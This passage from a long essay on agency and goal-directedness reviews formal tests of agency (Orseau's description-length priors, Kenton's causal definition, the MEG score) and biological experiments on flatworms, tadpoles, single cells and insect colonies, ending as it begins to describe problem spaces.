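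The agent family's prior must likewise be split among the possible goals. If the thing could equally well have been heading for any of four foods, the goal that fits starts with a quarter of that prior, and the odds drop to about 151 to 1. They drop slightly less if the other three goals also explain some of the moves. In general, a description that takes $\ell$ bits to write down gets a prior weight of $2^{-\ell}$. The table needs two bits per square, ten in all, so its prior weight is $2^{-10}$, or 1/1,024.

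Under this rule, the agent description can never win by more than a fixed amount, however long we watch. This is because a mechanical description can include a planner, as in "work out the shortest route to the food and take it", and is then longer than the agent description only by the length of the planner. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising descriptions for the computing time they use. But their scheme doesn't count the time agents spend planning, so almost anything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest a heavier penalty on complicated goals, such as $2^{-2\ell}$. Whether a system is judged to be an agent therefore depends partly on which penalties the observer chooses.

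The experiments used a simpler version, in which a triangle moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which were its only possible goals. The device descriptions could use only the triangle's last move and what lay directly in front of it. The odds below follow from the reported probabilities.

| Path | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 25 steps in circles | Device | over 200 million to 1 |
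| Straight to a balloon | Agent | about 940 to 1 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | about 98,000 to 1 |
| 100 random moves | Device | about 12 to 1 |

The inefficient walk was better evidence of a goal than the direct one because it was longer and the balloon was hard to reach. Giving every move a probability of one quarter would have predicted the random moves better than either family did, so "device" here means only that the device family predicted them less poorly than the other family.

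In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The agent description explained this movement much better than the device description if it allowed for changes of goal, but worse if it assumed a single goal throughout. An observer who assumes that agents keep a single goal will therefore fail to recognize some agents that change theirs.

The method can count a system as an agent even if it only reacts. One part of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, picks a move from the current position without searching ahead. A mechanical description of this part would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. For a falling stone, the mechanical description is better, because Newton's laws explain why the stone follows a parabola and "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't.

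### Changing what actions do

These tests use only what the system actually did, so an accident can look like a goal. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) give the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. They also point out that a short description has no advantage when there is hardly any behaviour to describe, such as a single choice between two options.

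*Discovering Agents* defines an agent causally, as a system that would adapt its *policy*, its rule for choosing actions, if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that learned its customers had become more sensitive to price would probably change its price. A rock in a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

In the paper's main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go 75% of the time and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. Suppose the ice gets worse and sends the mouse the wrong way 75% of the time. The two probabilities swap, so a mouse that wants cheese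 should set off to the left, away from where the cheese usually is. A mouse that simply likes going right would still set off to the right.

To find agents in this way, an experimenter would:

1. List the variables (the mouse's choice, its position, whether it gets the cheese) and the mechanism behind each one (its decision rule, the ice, the placing of the cheese).
2. Change one mechanism at a time, over enough trials for the mouse to learn about the change, and see whether its decision rule changes.
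3. Separate ends from means. If position no longer affects whether the mouse gets cheese, it should stop caring how slippery the ice is, so position was only a means.
4. Make the mouse's choice ineffective. If it chose for the sake of the cheese, its decision rule should no longer respond to where the cheese is.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the right decisions and goals under five assumptions. One is that every agent makes the best available choice in every situation. Real animals don't, so the proof covers only ideal agents, and the procedure would treat a mouse that never noticed the change in the ice like the rock. The procedure also goes wrong when two agents share a goal. If a human and a robot have the same utility function, it assigns all their decisions to one agent, so deciding whether a group is an agent takes a separate causal test.

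### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no answer with a number. They also object that Kenton's procedure depends on which variables the modeller labels as mechanisms, since the same mouse counts as an agent with the labels and not without them. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the improvement in our predictions when we assume that the system pursues a utility function $U$ instead of guessing at random:

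$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\hat\pi\in\Pi_U}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_D\left(\log\hat\pi(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's actual policy, $D$ runs over its decisions, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is what it can respond to at each one, and $|D|$ is the number of options. The set $\Pi_U$ contains the predictions that the goal allows. For every attainable level of success, it includes the policy that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as possible, so a system doesn't have to be competent to count as having a goal. For a single decision, these policies choose each option with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta u}$, where $u$ is the option's expected utility and $\beta$ is a rationality parameter. A $\beta$ of zero means choosing at random, and a very large $\beta$ means nearly always choosing the best option.

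Suppose a mouse can tell which side the cheese is on and goes to it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. With $\beta=\log 2$, the options have weights of 2 and ½, which gives the observed 80%. In natural logarithms, this model's average score is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, against −0.69 for random guessing. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

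We can also read these numbers as the strength of evidence. Each choice by the 80% mouse multiplies the odds that it wants cheese, rather than moves at random, by about 1.2 on average. Each choice by the perfect mouse doubles them. Starting from even odds, we would need to watch about 36 choices by the first mouse to reach 1,000 to 1, and ten by the second.

MEG is zero for a system that acts at random, and for any outcome that the system can't affect. If we don't know the goal, we can search through many utility functions and take the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG with both known and unknown goals on a simulated walker that had to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. The best policy scored 37.8 when one square counted as the goal and 16.8 when three did, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence that the walker is aiming for it. When the algorithm searched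 for the best-fitting goal, the score stayed between 32 and 36, since the walker still headed for the nearest squares.

These experiments were small, and the measure has weaknesses that larger ones wouldn't fix. It can't always separate a means from an end. The mouse on the ice scores at least as highly for reaching the right-hand square as for getting the cheese, because its choice affects the cheese only through its position. The rock in the pipe also gets the maximum score, log 10, if we treat its size as a choice among ten and only one size blocks the pipe. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a MEG score applies only to the conditions under which it was measured, and suggest that measuring again after an intervention may help.

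### The thermostat

Whether a thermostat passes the disturbance test depends on what "another route" means. If someone opens a window on a cold day, the heater runs for longer until the room is back at 20 degrees, whatever temperature it had dropped to. The thermostat therefore passes if another route means a different series of temperatures. It fails if another route means a different method, because it has no other way to warm the room when the heater breaks.

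A thermostat is a borderline case for Orseau and colleagues too, because the rule "if it is cold, heat" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. It scores as high on MEG as the perfect mouse, at 0.69 for each decision to switch the heater on or off.

Kenton and colleagues imagine changing the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat would still switch the heater on whenever the room was too cold, so by their definition it isn't an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would probably have built it differently, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They say the same about most AI systems trained by trial and error. Retraining would produce a new policy, but the finished policy won't adapt on its own.

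We can combine this experiment with MEG. After the change, the thermostat still scores 0.69, because a system that always takes the worst option is as predictable as one that always takes the best. MacDermott and colleagues mention a simple fix, making the score negative for any policy that does worse than chance. The thermostat's score then drops from 0.69 to −0.69 and stays there, while a mouse with its actions reversed could learn and bring its score back up to 0.69.

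*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) builds on Kenton's definition and treats agency as a matter of degree. It still excludes the thermostat, because a thermostat has no model of the effects of its actions and can't adapt when those effects change. Excluding it seems right for anyone who wants to know what will happen if the equipment changes. But someone who only wants to predict tomorrow's room temperature can treat the thermostat as an agent and predict it just as well.

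### Goals that fit anything

A constant utility function fits any behaviour, but its predictions are vacuous, as Jørgensen and colleagues note. The formal tests handle this case well. If every move is equally good, the goal model gives every move the same probability and predicts no better than the mechanical model, so MEG is zero. The system also has no reason to change its policy when the world changes.

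Goals invented to fit whatever a system does are harder to exclude. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, suggest that a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Orseau and colleagues would penalise such a goal for its complexity. MacDermott and colleagues would not count a system's own actions among the outcomes it might care about, because otherwise any predictable system would get a perfect score for "wanting" to do exactly what it does. Both remedies work, but each requires the observer to make a choice that the system's behaviour doesn't determine.

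Abel and colleagues conclude that we can only measure agency relative to a frame of reference, which consists of four choices:

- *A boundary.* In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a person holds a stick, and whether the stick belongs to the person depends on what they are doing with it.
- *A set of causal variables*, to determine whether the system is the source of its own actions. When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, for example, the source is the ball and its operator.
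- *A principle for which goals count.* Even a broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees fits the goal "set the temperature to 20".
- *A standard for adapting.* A thermostat adapts if any change in its output counts, but not if only a change in its rule counts.

Kenton and colleagues accept this point about variables. If we leave the cheese out of the model of the mouse, their procedure gives a position as the mouse's goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behaviour or by looking for goals inside a system. It recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations instead.

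The four choices are real, but some ways of making them may be better than others. Abel and colleagues call the choices arbitrary but also suggest that we might select frames by how well they predict and explain. They acknowledge that they have no formal definition of a frame and no proof of their claim.

Dennett's answer to the Martians, that the pattern in the broker's movements is real, also applies to the mouse. The pattern covers movements the broker never made. Similarly, we can use "it wants the cheese" to predict what the mouse will do on ice it has never walked on, which we couldn't do with only a list of its past moves.

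An observer's starting odds matter less as evidence accumulates. Suppose one person starts with even odds that the thing on the grid is an agent and another starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against. If each move multiplies the odds by 3.6, the second person needs only six more moves than the first to become at least as confident. But more evidence won't settle a disagreement about where the system's boundary lies. Someone who tests the thermostat alone and someone who tests it together with its makers can watch it for years and still disagree, because they are testing different systems. A claim that a system has a goal should therefore specify what is inside the system, which outcomes the observer measured and what would have counted as adapting.

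## Applying the tests to cells, tissues and insect colonies

Many of the experiments cited as evidence of goals in living tissue come from Levin's laboratory at Tufts University, or from colleagues there who share some of his questions. His framework, *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, draws no sharp line between minds and mechanisms and treats each system's degree of agency as a question for experiment. By its standard, the best description of a system is the one that gives the most prediction and control for the least effort and knowledge.

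Levin suspects that biologists overlook systems they could train, as people train dogs, without rewiring them. In computer models, some networks of genes that switch one another on and off learn to associate one stimulus with another, even though they look like plain machinery. If real gene networks do too, doctors might train them with timed pulses of a drug.

The framework also covers compound agents. For Levin, a self pursues goals, owns memories that link different experiences, and is what rewards and punishments act on, all at a larger scale than any of its parts could manage. When a rat learns to press a lever for food, different cells press the lever and digest the food, so the memory connecting the two belongs to the whole rat. Levin adds that the whole changes which options are easy for its parts, much as the shape of a bowl determines where a marble stops even though the marble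 only follows gravity.

Levin says that readers can explore his proposals about electrical signals in tissue without accepting that minds are everywhere. The experimental results could therefore be valid even if his framework is wrong.

### How a tissue could store a shape

Cells keep a voltage across their outer membranes by moving ions in and out. *Gap junctions* are channels that let ions and small molecules pass directly between neighbouring cells. Nogi and Levin (2005) proposed that these channels carry long-range signals in regenerating flatworms. The cells at a wound have to build either a head or a tail, and which one they should build depends on what is at the other end of the body. If a tail is already there, they should build a head.

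A simple model shows how the connections matter. Let $E_i$ be the voltage that cell $i$ would have on its own, $g$ the strength of its pull towards that voltage, and $G$ the strength of its gap junctions:

$$\frac{dV_i}{dt}=g(E_i-V_i)+G\sum_j(V_j-V_i).$$

This has the same form as the slime mould equation. Suppose two cells would sit at −20 and −60 millivolts on their own. If gap junctions connect them and $G=2g$, they settle at −36 and −44. Each cell's voltage now depends on both cells. Blocking the gap junctions returns the voltages to −20 and −60, and unblocking the junctions restores −36 and −44.

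So this network has no memory, because it returns to its only resting pattern whenever the block ends. To store anything, the cells also need feedback that holds a voltage in place once it has changed. A minimal example, in rescaled units, is the equation $dV/dt=V-V^3$, which has stable states at −1 and +1. A brief push past zero moves the system from one state to the other, where it stays. *Vertically- and horizontally-transmitted memories* proposes that many tissues outside the brain record past events in stable changes to such circuits.

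A body could hold a pattern of high and low voltages from front to back that no single cell contains, just as no single pixel contains a picture. To find out whether the pattern also works as a goal, researchers have to change it and see whether the body then grows into a different shape.

### Flatworms with two heads

Durant, Morokuma and colleagues (2017), in *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*, did this with the flatworm *Dugesia japonica*. They cut off the heads and tails and kept the trunks for two or three days in octanol, which blocks gap junctions. The worms then regenerated in spring water. Octanol washes out of the tissue within 24 hours, and the team scored the worms 21 days after the cut.

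About a quarter of the trunks grew a head at each end. Most of the others looked normal, and most experimenters would have concluded that the treatment hadn't worked on them. Durant and colleagues cut these normal-looking worms again, up to eight weeks after the first cut. Almost a quarter grew two heads in plain water, whereas untreated worms cut the same way always grow one.

| Worms before the cut | Treatment after the cut | Result |
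|---|---|---|
| Never treated (almost 600) | Octanol | 25% two-headed, 72% normal-looking, about 3% eyeless |
| Normal-looking after octanol (155) | Water | 23% two-headed |
| Normal-looking after octanol (439) | Octanol again | 24.5% two-headed |
| Two-headed (100) | Water | 100% two-headed |
| Two-headed (102) | Drug that makes cells more negative | 34% one-headed |
| Normal-looking after octanol (100) | Drug that makes cells more negative | 1% two-headed |

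The normal-looking worms therefore carried a hidden change. The team found no difference between them and untreated worms in the activity of several head and tail genes or in the distribution of dividing stem cells, though some of these comparisons used as few as five animals. A voltage-sensitive dye did show a difference. The head is normally less negative than the tail, but in the treated worms that went on to grow two heads, the tail had become less negative, like a head.

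The drug in the last two rows tests whether voltage helps to cause the change or merely accompanies it. About 35 of the 102 two-headed worms grew back with one head, and they stayed one-headed through at least four more rounds of cutting. If they had only returned to the hidden state, we would expect about nine to have grown a second head after the first of those cuts. This is good evidence that voltage helps to control the outcome. The evidence about where the pattern is stored is weaker, because the dye shows only about the outermost 50 micrometres of tissue, and two thirds of the two-headed worms did not respond to the drug.

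An engineer could accept all these results and still describe the worm as a switch that stays in whichever of two positions it is put. Pietak, Bischof and colleagues (2019), a team that includes Levin, built a detailed mechanical model that accounts for the head and tail outcomes of many different treatments, and their tests of it suggested that the nervous system is a source of instructions about which end is which. Another rival explanation involves the molecules that mark cells' positions in the body. *Positional information specifies the site of organ regeneration and not tissue maintenance* reports that these signals determine where an organ regrows but do not by themselves determine where existing tissue is maintained. A worm could therefore keep its present shape while carrying instructions for another, without containing any picture of a target.

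Flatworm fragments have a goal by the disturbance test, because many different pieces regrow the same body, and changing a stored state changes the body they regrow. That puts them roughly level with a thermostat, whose target can also be reset. Better evidence for something more would come from blocking the usual way of building a head and finding that the tissue used another, or from exposing the worms to a problem their ancestors never met, as Levin's group did with barium. It would also help to know how many body shapes the stored state can specify. *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* reports that octanol made a related species grow heads resembling those of several other species. A two-position switch is therefore too simple a model for that species, although a switch with more positions might be adequate.

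### Tadpoles that correct their faces

Unlike the flatworm experiments, which changed the apparent target, the tadpole experiments moved the parts and left the target alone. In *Normalized Shape and Location of Perturbed Craniofacial Structures in the Xenopus Tadpole* (2012), Vandenberg, Adams and Levin disrupted a proton pump in frog embryos, which altered cell voltage, acidity and gene activity and produced a wide range of facial defects. Some of the abnormal features became normal over time. The correction that the team measured happened while the animals were still tadpoles, although popular accounts describe scrambled tadpoles growing into largely normal frogs.

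Pinet, Deolankar and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive correction of craniofacial defects in pre-metamorphic Xenopus laevis tadpoles*, tested the same idea with four other treatments. The drug thioridazine gave tadpoles rectangular heads and misplaced features. The share with severely malformed facial cartilage fell from more than 60% at an early stage to 13% a few stages later. The error in the angle between their nostrils and the midline of the face shrank from more than 10 degrees to less than 3. Among tadpoles given a treatment that hinders cartilage formation, the share with malformed cartilage fell from about 80% to 43%. Ethanol caused milder damage, and severe cases fell from 24% to 12%.

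The fourth treatment, the drug ICI 118,551, left 90–98% of the tadpoles with severely malformed or missing cartilage at every stage. Pinet and colleagues concluded that tadpoles can reshape cartilage but can't make missing pieces. In *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles*, Jones, Fonticella and McLaughlin (2025) found that tadpoles also failed to repair faces damaged by the drug ivermectin, which stayed abnormal or got worse. Eye shape was normal at first but later became abnormal, and one measure of the lower jaw worsened in every animal.

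The ivermectin tadpoles need explaining if the tissue steers towards a correct face. Ivermectin opens chloride channels, so it may have damaged the electrical pattern that Levin thinks holds the target. However, Vandenberg's treatment also altered voltage, and some of those faces recovered. Jones and colleagues also found unusual nerve patterns and suggest that nerves may help correct the face.

The simplest alternative explanation is that the tadpoles grew and the defects became less noticeable. The facial angles Pinet and colleagues measured count against this, because enlarging a face evenly leaves its angles unchanged. A stronger alternative is local feedback, in which cartilage, muscle and eye push on one another until the forces balance. This wouldn't require the tadpole to store a representation of a normal face. Neither would the other findings of Pinet and colleagues, which were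 increased activity in genes for two enzymes that help remodel tissue and evidence that a hormone other than thyroid hormone may trigger the process.

An experimenter could distinguish these readings by moving one feature different distances in both directions. If a target controls the correction, the feature should move back from either side and stop at the same place, and removing a neighbouring structure should have little effect on where it stops. Under local feedback, removing that structure should change the stopping place.

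### Cells that lose contact with their neighbours

If gap junctions let cells take part in a larger goal, a cell that loses its gap junctions should fall back on smaller goals, such as feeding and dividing. Levin interprets some cancers this way, as a shrinking of the "cognitive light cone", the extent in space and time of the largest goal a system can pursue. Loewenstein and Kanno (1966) reported that normal liver cells in rats are electrically connected while cells from liver tumours are not. *Endogenous bioelectrical networks store non genetic patterning information during development and regeneration*, a review by Levin, links voltage patterns to the formation and spread of tumours.

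Chernet and Levin (2013) tested the link between cell voltage and tumours in frog embryos. They introduced human cancer genes, which produced tumour-like growths. When they also gave some of the cells extra ion channels that kept their voltage strongly negative, fewer growths appeared, although the cancer proteins were still present. This is hard to explain if the cancer gene alone determines what the cell does.

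The role of gap junctions is less clear. When Chernet, Fields and Levin (2015) disrupted them in embryos carrying a mutated form of the cancer gene KRAS, tumours became less common, and the effect was largest when the disruption was far from the mutated cells. If isolation simply caused cells to stop pursuing the body's goal, tumours should have become more common. The result fits better with gap junctions carrying several kinds of signal, some of which promote tumours.

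The ordinary explanation is that neighbouring cells send molecules that restrain growth, and a cell that stops receiving them divides. If that is right, supplying the missing molecule to a cell that is still isolated should be enough to restrain it. If Levin is right, a reconnected cell should also resume its part in building an organ, and its behaviour should depend on which organ surrounds it.

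### Learning in single cells

Some cells are also whole organisms, and the usual evidence that they have more than fixed responses is learning. In the 1950s the psychologist Beatrice Gelber tried to train *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism that swims and eats bacteria. *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* (Gershman, Balbi and colleagues, 2021) describes her experiments. Gelber repeatedly lowered a wire into the culture for 15 seconds, coating it with bacteria on every third trial. Afterwards, more of the cells clung to the wire even when it was clean. Cells exposed only to a clean wire didn't do this, and neither did untrained cells.

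Gelber later reported that the effect could last up to 12 hours. Three hours after training, it remained if she had spaced the trials out but not if she had run them close together. Animals also often retain training longer when the trials are spaced out.

The psychologist Donald Jensen objected that the coated wire left bacteria behind in the water, so the cells might simply have gathered where the food was. Katz and Deterline replicated Gelber's result but found that it vanished if they stirred the water vigorously before the final test. They took this to mean that stirring had dispersed the leftover bacteria. Gershman and colleagues suggest instead that the cells stopped responding to the wire because stirring spread bacteria everywhere, so the wire no longer predicted food. Animals also stop responding to a signal in that situation. One reviewer remarked that even a well-trained rat might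 not run its maze just after being shaken, and the stirred cells might likewise have been too disturbed to perform.

The result of the stirring experiment could be explained by either learning or leftover bacteria. A more informative test would put trained cells into water from an untrained culture, and untrained cells into water from a trained one. The untrained cells should cling to the wire if leftover bacteria cause the effect, while the trained cells should cling to it if they have learned.

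Other results on learning in single cells were mixed. *Paramecium* cells in a narrow tube escape faster with practice by swimming downwards, which looks like learning. But when Hinkle and Wood tried this with *Stentor*, a trumpet-shaped single-celled organism, the cells swam downwards more often even when the exit was at the top. Hennessey and colleagues found stronger evidence in 1979. They trained *Paramecium* to avoid a vibration that predicted an unpleasant stimulus, and the effect disappeared when the vibration no longer predicted it, as expected in learning by association. Experiments with shock and heat gave inconsistent results.

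A failed replication can also be misleading. In 1906 the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings described how *Stentor roeseli* responds to repeated irritation with a series of different actions, such as bending away, contracting and finally letting go of its perch. Later researchers used a different species and failed to reproduce the series, and experts largely dismissed it. A 2019 study used *S. roeseli* and confirmed Jennings's account. The series shows that the cell's internal state changes with experience, but a fixed sequence that advances with each irritation could produce much of this behavior.

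Researchers agree more about habituation, in which an organism stops responding to a harmless stimulus. *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists* describes it in *Stentor* and in slime moulds, which can pass it to one another when their cells fuse. Claims of conditioning also continue to appear, including one by De la Fuente, Bringas and colleagues (2019) in *Evidence of conditioned behavior in amoebae*. Gershman and colleagues consider Gelber's demonstration convincing. That seems too strong while Jensen's explanation has not been ruled out, but the confident dismissal of her work was not justified either.

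### How a swarm chooses a nest

When a honeybee colony splits, thousands of bees leave with the old queen and cluster on a branch while a few hundred scouts look for a new home. A scout that finds a good cavity returns and dances to advertise it, and other scouts go to inspect it. The swarm moves once enough scouts have gathered at one site. Seeley and Buhrman (2001) offered swarms five boxes, only one of them good, and the swarms chose it in four of five trials. Swarms choosing at random would do that well less than 1% of the time.

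In *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms* (2012), Thomas Seeley and colleagues showed how a swarm avoids a tie. They set out two identical boxes and marked the scouts at each with a different colour. Scouts sometimes butt a dancing bee with their heads and give a short buzz, after which the dancer is more likely to stop. Scouts aimed these signals mostly at bees dancing for the other box.

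We can follow the effect in a simplified version of their model. Let $A$ and $B$ be the shares of scouts committed to each box and $U$ the share committed to neither. Then

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=\gamma U+\rho UA-\alpha A-\sigma AB,$$

and the equation for $B$ has the same form. Scouts discover a box at rate $\gamma$, dancers recruit others at rate $\rho$, committed scouts lose interest at rate $\alpha$, and stop signals work at rate $\sigma$. Subtracting one equation from the other gives the growth of any lead:

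$$\frac{d(A-B)}{dt}=(\rho U-\alpha)(A-B).$$

Suppose $\gamma=0.1$, $\rho=1$ and $\alpha=0.2$. A small lead then grows only while more than 20% of the scouts are uncommitted. Without stop signals, an evenly divided swarm settles with 16% uncommitted, so any small lead shrinks and the swarm stays divided. If $\sigma=2$, stop signals return enough scouts to the uncommitted group to keep it at 50% when the swarm is evenly divided, so any small lead grows until one box wins.

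In similar models of decisions in the brain, two groups of neurons gather evidence for different options and inhibit each other. This weakens the objection that a swarm is "only feedback", because the same could be said of the neurons, but it doesn't show that the swarm has a brain's other abilities. One could measure the model's rates in individual bees and use them to predict what a swarm does in a new situation, such as when the winning box floods after most scouts have committed to it. If the prediction is right, "the swarm wants the best site" is a convenient summary. If the swarm does better than the measured rates allow, for instance by taking longer to decide when a mistake would do more harm, the model is missing something that the goal description captures.

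### Ants that avoid a decoy

A colony can also choose more consistently than its members. Decoys influence the choices of people and many animals. For example, someone undecided between a cheap camera and a good, expensive one may come to prefer the good one after seeing a third that costs as much but is worse. The third camera shouldn't affect the choice, since nobody would buy it.

*Temnothorax* ants prefer dark nests with small entrances. Edwards and Pratt (2009) gave colonies a choice between two nests, one darker and the other with a smaller entrance, and then added a decoy that was clearly worse than one of them. The colonies' preferences did not shift. Sasaki and Pratt (2011) compared whole colonies to ants choosing alone and found that decoys changed the lone ants' choices but not the colonies'.

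The colony probably avoids the error because most of its ants visit only one site, so they can't compare it with a decoy. Each ant takes longer to recruit others to a poor site than to a good one, and these differences add up in favor of the good site.

This explanation predicts that the decoy effect will return if experimenters make every ant visit all the sites before recruiting begins. A colony's advantage also depends on the task. Sasaki and colleagues (2013) found that colonies beat single ants at telling apart two nests of similar brightness, but not when the difference was large. So assuming that a colony chooses rationally predicts its behavior well on some tasks and poorly on others, and one needs to know the mechanism to tell which.

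### Whether biology needs agents

*Basal cognition* is the study of memory, learning and decisions in organisms and tissues without brains. The sharpest recent criticism of this work, and of calls to put agency into evolutionary theory, is *Biological Agency: A Concept Without a Research Program* by James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne (2025). They reject the claim that agency is something physiology, development and natural selection can't explain. They argue that complicated feedback mechanisms at several scales, shaped by natural selection, explain the same phenomena better than agency does. They also find no evidence that thinking in terms of agency advances experimental research.

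Levin argues in reply that biologists worry too much about seeing minds where there are none and too little about missing real ones, and so fail to run useful experiments. The two-headed worms are his best example. Durant and colleagues suspected that a worm's target shape could differ from its present shape, so they cut animals that looked healthy and found the hidden change. But a biologist who had never thought about goals could have recut the same worms to look for delayed effects of the drug. Describing the worms as having a goal helped suggest the experiment, but voltages and drugs explain the result.

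*Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* defends a stronger position. It argues that mechanistic thinking since the seventeenth century has pushed aside the obvious fact that organisms are themselves active. On this view, agency is a property of the organism that a list of its parts leaves out. DiFrisco and Gawne can accept that organisms are active and still ask which measurement would differ if the stronger claim were true.

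Bourrat and Barron (2026) take a middle position in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*. In their thought experiment, a system is put at a random place in its normal environment, and it is a candidate for having goals only if it can maintain itself and reproduce there. A gene moved around inside a cell can't copy itself, and most organs and tissues die unless a surgeon reconnects them. Free-living cells pass, as do many cells within a body, most organisms, and social insect colonies, such as the hives that beekeepers routinely move.

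This test would exclude a tadpole's face, since the face can't survive on its own. A flatworm's trunk does much better because it regrows into a whole worm, and Bourrat and Barron note that planarian tissue is unusual. However, their test picks out systems that can sustain themselves, and a system can steer towards a state without being able to do that. A homing torpedo, for example, steers but can't reproduce. So it can still be useful to describe a face as moving towards a target even though it fails the test, and Bourrat and Barron agree that goal talk can be helpful shorthand for parts that have no goals of their own.

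They warn that people start to take the shorthand literally. Biologists once said that worker bees exist to serve the queen, and this hid how much the workers collectively control her. They name Levin's work as a prime example of unclear goal language, because readers often can't tell whether he means that tissues have goals or only behave as if they did. Levin sees the difference as one of degree and advises against putting quotation marks around words like "knows". That is consistent with his gradualism, but it leaves readers to work out how much each claim commits them to.

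### Patterns from outside the body

In *Ingressing Minds* (2025), Levin goes well beyond any of these experiments, arguing that bodies draw on patterns that exist independently of genes and environment. He starts with an example from geometry. If natural selection favours a triangle of a certain shape and the first two angles have evolved, the third does not have to evolve separately, because the angles of a flat triangle always add up to 180 degrees, a fact that no gene encodes and no physical event made true.

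Levin then turns to artificial creatures such as xenobots, small clusters of frog cells that swim on their own. Their cells have a long evolutionary history, but selection never favoured these bodies or their behaviour. He suggests that both come from the "Platonic" space of his wider views, a structured set of possible patterns that includes mathematical truths and patterns we would recognise as kinds of mind. If so, building new creatures is a way to explore that space.

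Whether this is still naturalistic depends partly on what the space is meant to do. Many philosophers and mathematicians think mathematical truths exist independently of the physical world, and nobody considers their physics suspect for it. Levin also presents his view as a research programme with experiments to run. But a truth about triangles limits which shapes are possible without moving any cell into place. If the patterns only limit what matter can do, ordinary physics and the mathematics it already uses account for them. If they affect matter in some further way, Levin has to explain how, and experimenters should be able to measure the difference.

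Bourrat and Barron don't discuss the proposal, but their distinction between weak and strong teleology applies to it. Weak teleology covers goals that physics and chemistry could in principle explain. Strong teleology covers goals that they could not, and Bourrat and Barron place it outside biology. Levin's experiments need only weak teleology. Xenobots don't clearly need more, because frog skin cells already have the beating hairs that xenobots use to swim, and a cluster of cells with beating hairs will move. A case for the pattern space would need a new creature whose form or behaviour was predicted in advance by the theory but not by a good model of its cells and their history.

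## Comparing how intelligent different systems are

The disturbance test can show that an ant colony and a flatworm fragment both have goals, but not which is better at reaching its goals. Researchers have proposed several measures of this ability, or of something close to it, most of them meant for systems of any size or material.

### The cognitive light cone

Levin (2019), in *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”*, describes the scale of a system's goals by its cognitive light cone, which extends to the most distant events, in space and time, that the system can measure and tries to regulate. The term comes from physics, where the light cone of an event contains everything that could have affected it or that it could affect, given that nothing travels faster than light.

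To draw one, we put the system at the centre of a graph. The vertical axis is time, and on it we mark how far back the system remembers and how far ahead it can anticipate. The horizontal axis is space, reduced from three dimensions to one, and on it we mark how far away the system can sense and act. Levin describes the results for a tick, a dog and a person. The table replaces the tick with a bacterium. The bacterium's entries and the length of the dog's memory are rough estimates.

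| System | Remembers | Anticipates | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | A few seconds | A few seconds | Its immediate surroundings |
| Dog | Years | Less than two weeks | Less than several miles |
| Person | About a century | Decades | The planet or beyond |

A bacterium swims towards richer patches of sugar by comparing the amount around it now with the amount a moment ago. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) points out that a person can buy sugar for a cake but can also work to stabilise food prices over the coming century, a goal that extends beyond their own lifetime.

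The cone measures how far a system's goals reach, and a system with far-reaching goals can be bad at achieving them. Someone who tries to stabilise food prices for a century will probably fail, while a bacterium often finds sugar. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, never had a goal beyond the current game. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* proposes that a wider cone is associated with better problem-solving "as a first approximation". That may well be true of animals, since natural selection is unlikely to favour goals they can't achieve, but checking it would require a separate measure of skill.

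*Biology, Buddhism, and AI* also distinguishes the cone from the range of states a system can physically reach. A drifting seed may cross an ocean without having a goal on the other side, and some people worry about the eventual death of the sun, though they won't live to see it.

The definition has changed. *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* (Chis-Ciure and Levin, 2025) defines the cone by the largest goal that a system can reliably achieve despite obstacles. Under this definition, most people's cones no longer include the century of food prices, and the measure partly depends on skill.

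*Stress sharing as cognitive glue for collective intelligences* measures the cone as the farthest distance that a simulated cell can use as a set point. Letting cells share their "stress", roughly how far they are from their preferred state, initially widened the cone.

Some cones are easy to rank because one contains the other. A dog's cone contains a bacterium's, and a person's contains a dog's. But if one system remembers for years and acts only within a metre, while another forgets after a second and acts across a kilometre, neither cone contains the other. Ranking them requires first deciding how to weigh distance against time.

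### Search efficiency

Chis-Ciure and Levin measure skill directly, by asking how much better a system does than blind search. They adapt an account of human problem-solving that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon published in 1972. A *problem space* has five parts:

- the states the system could be in, including the goal states
- the moves that take it from one state to another, each with a cost
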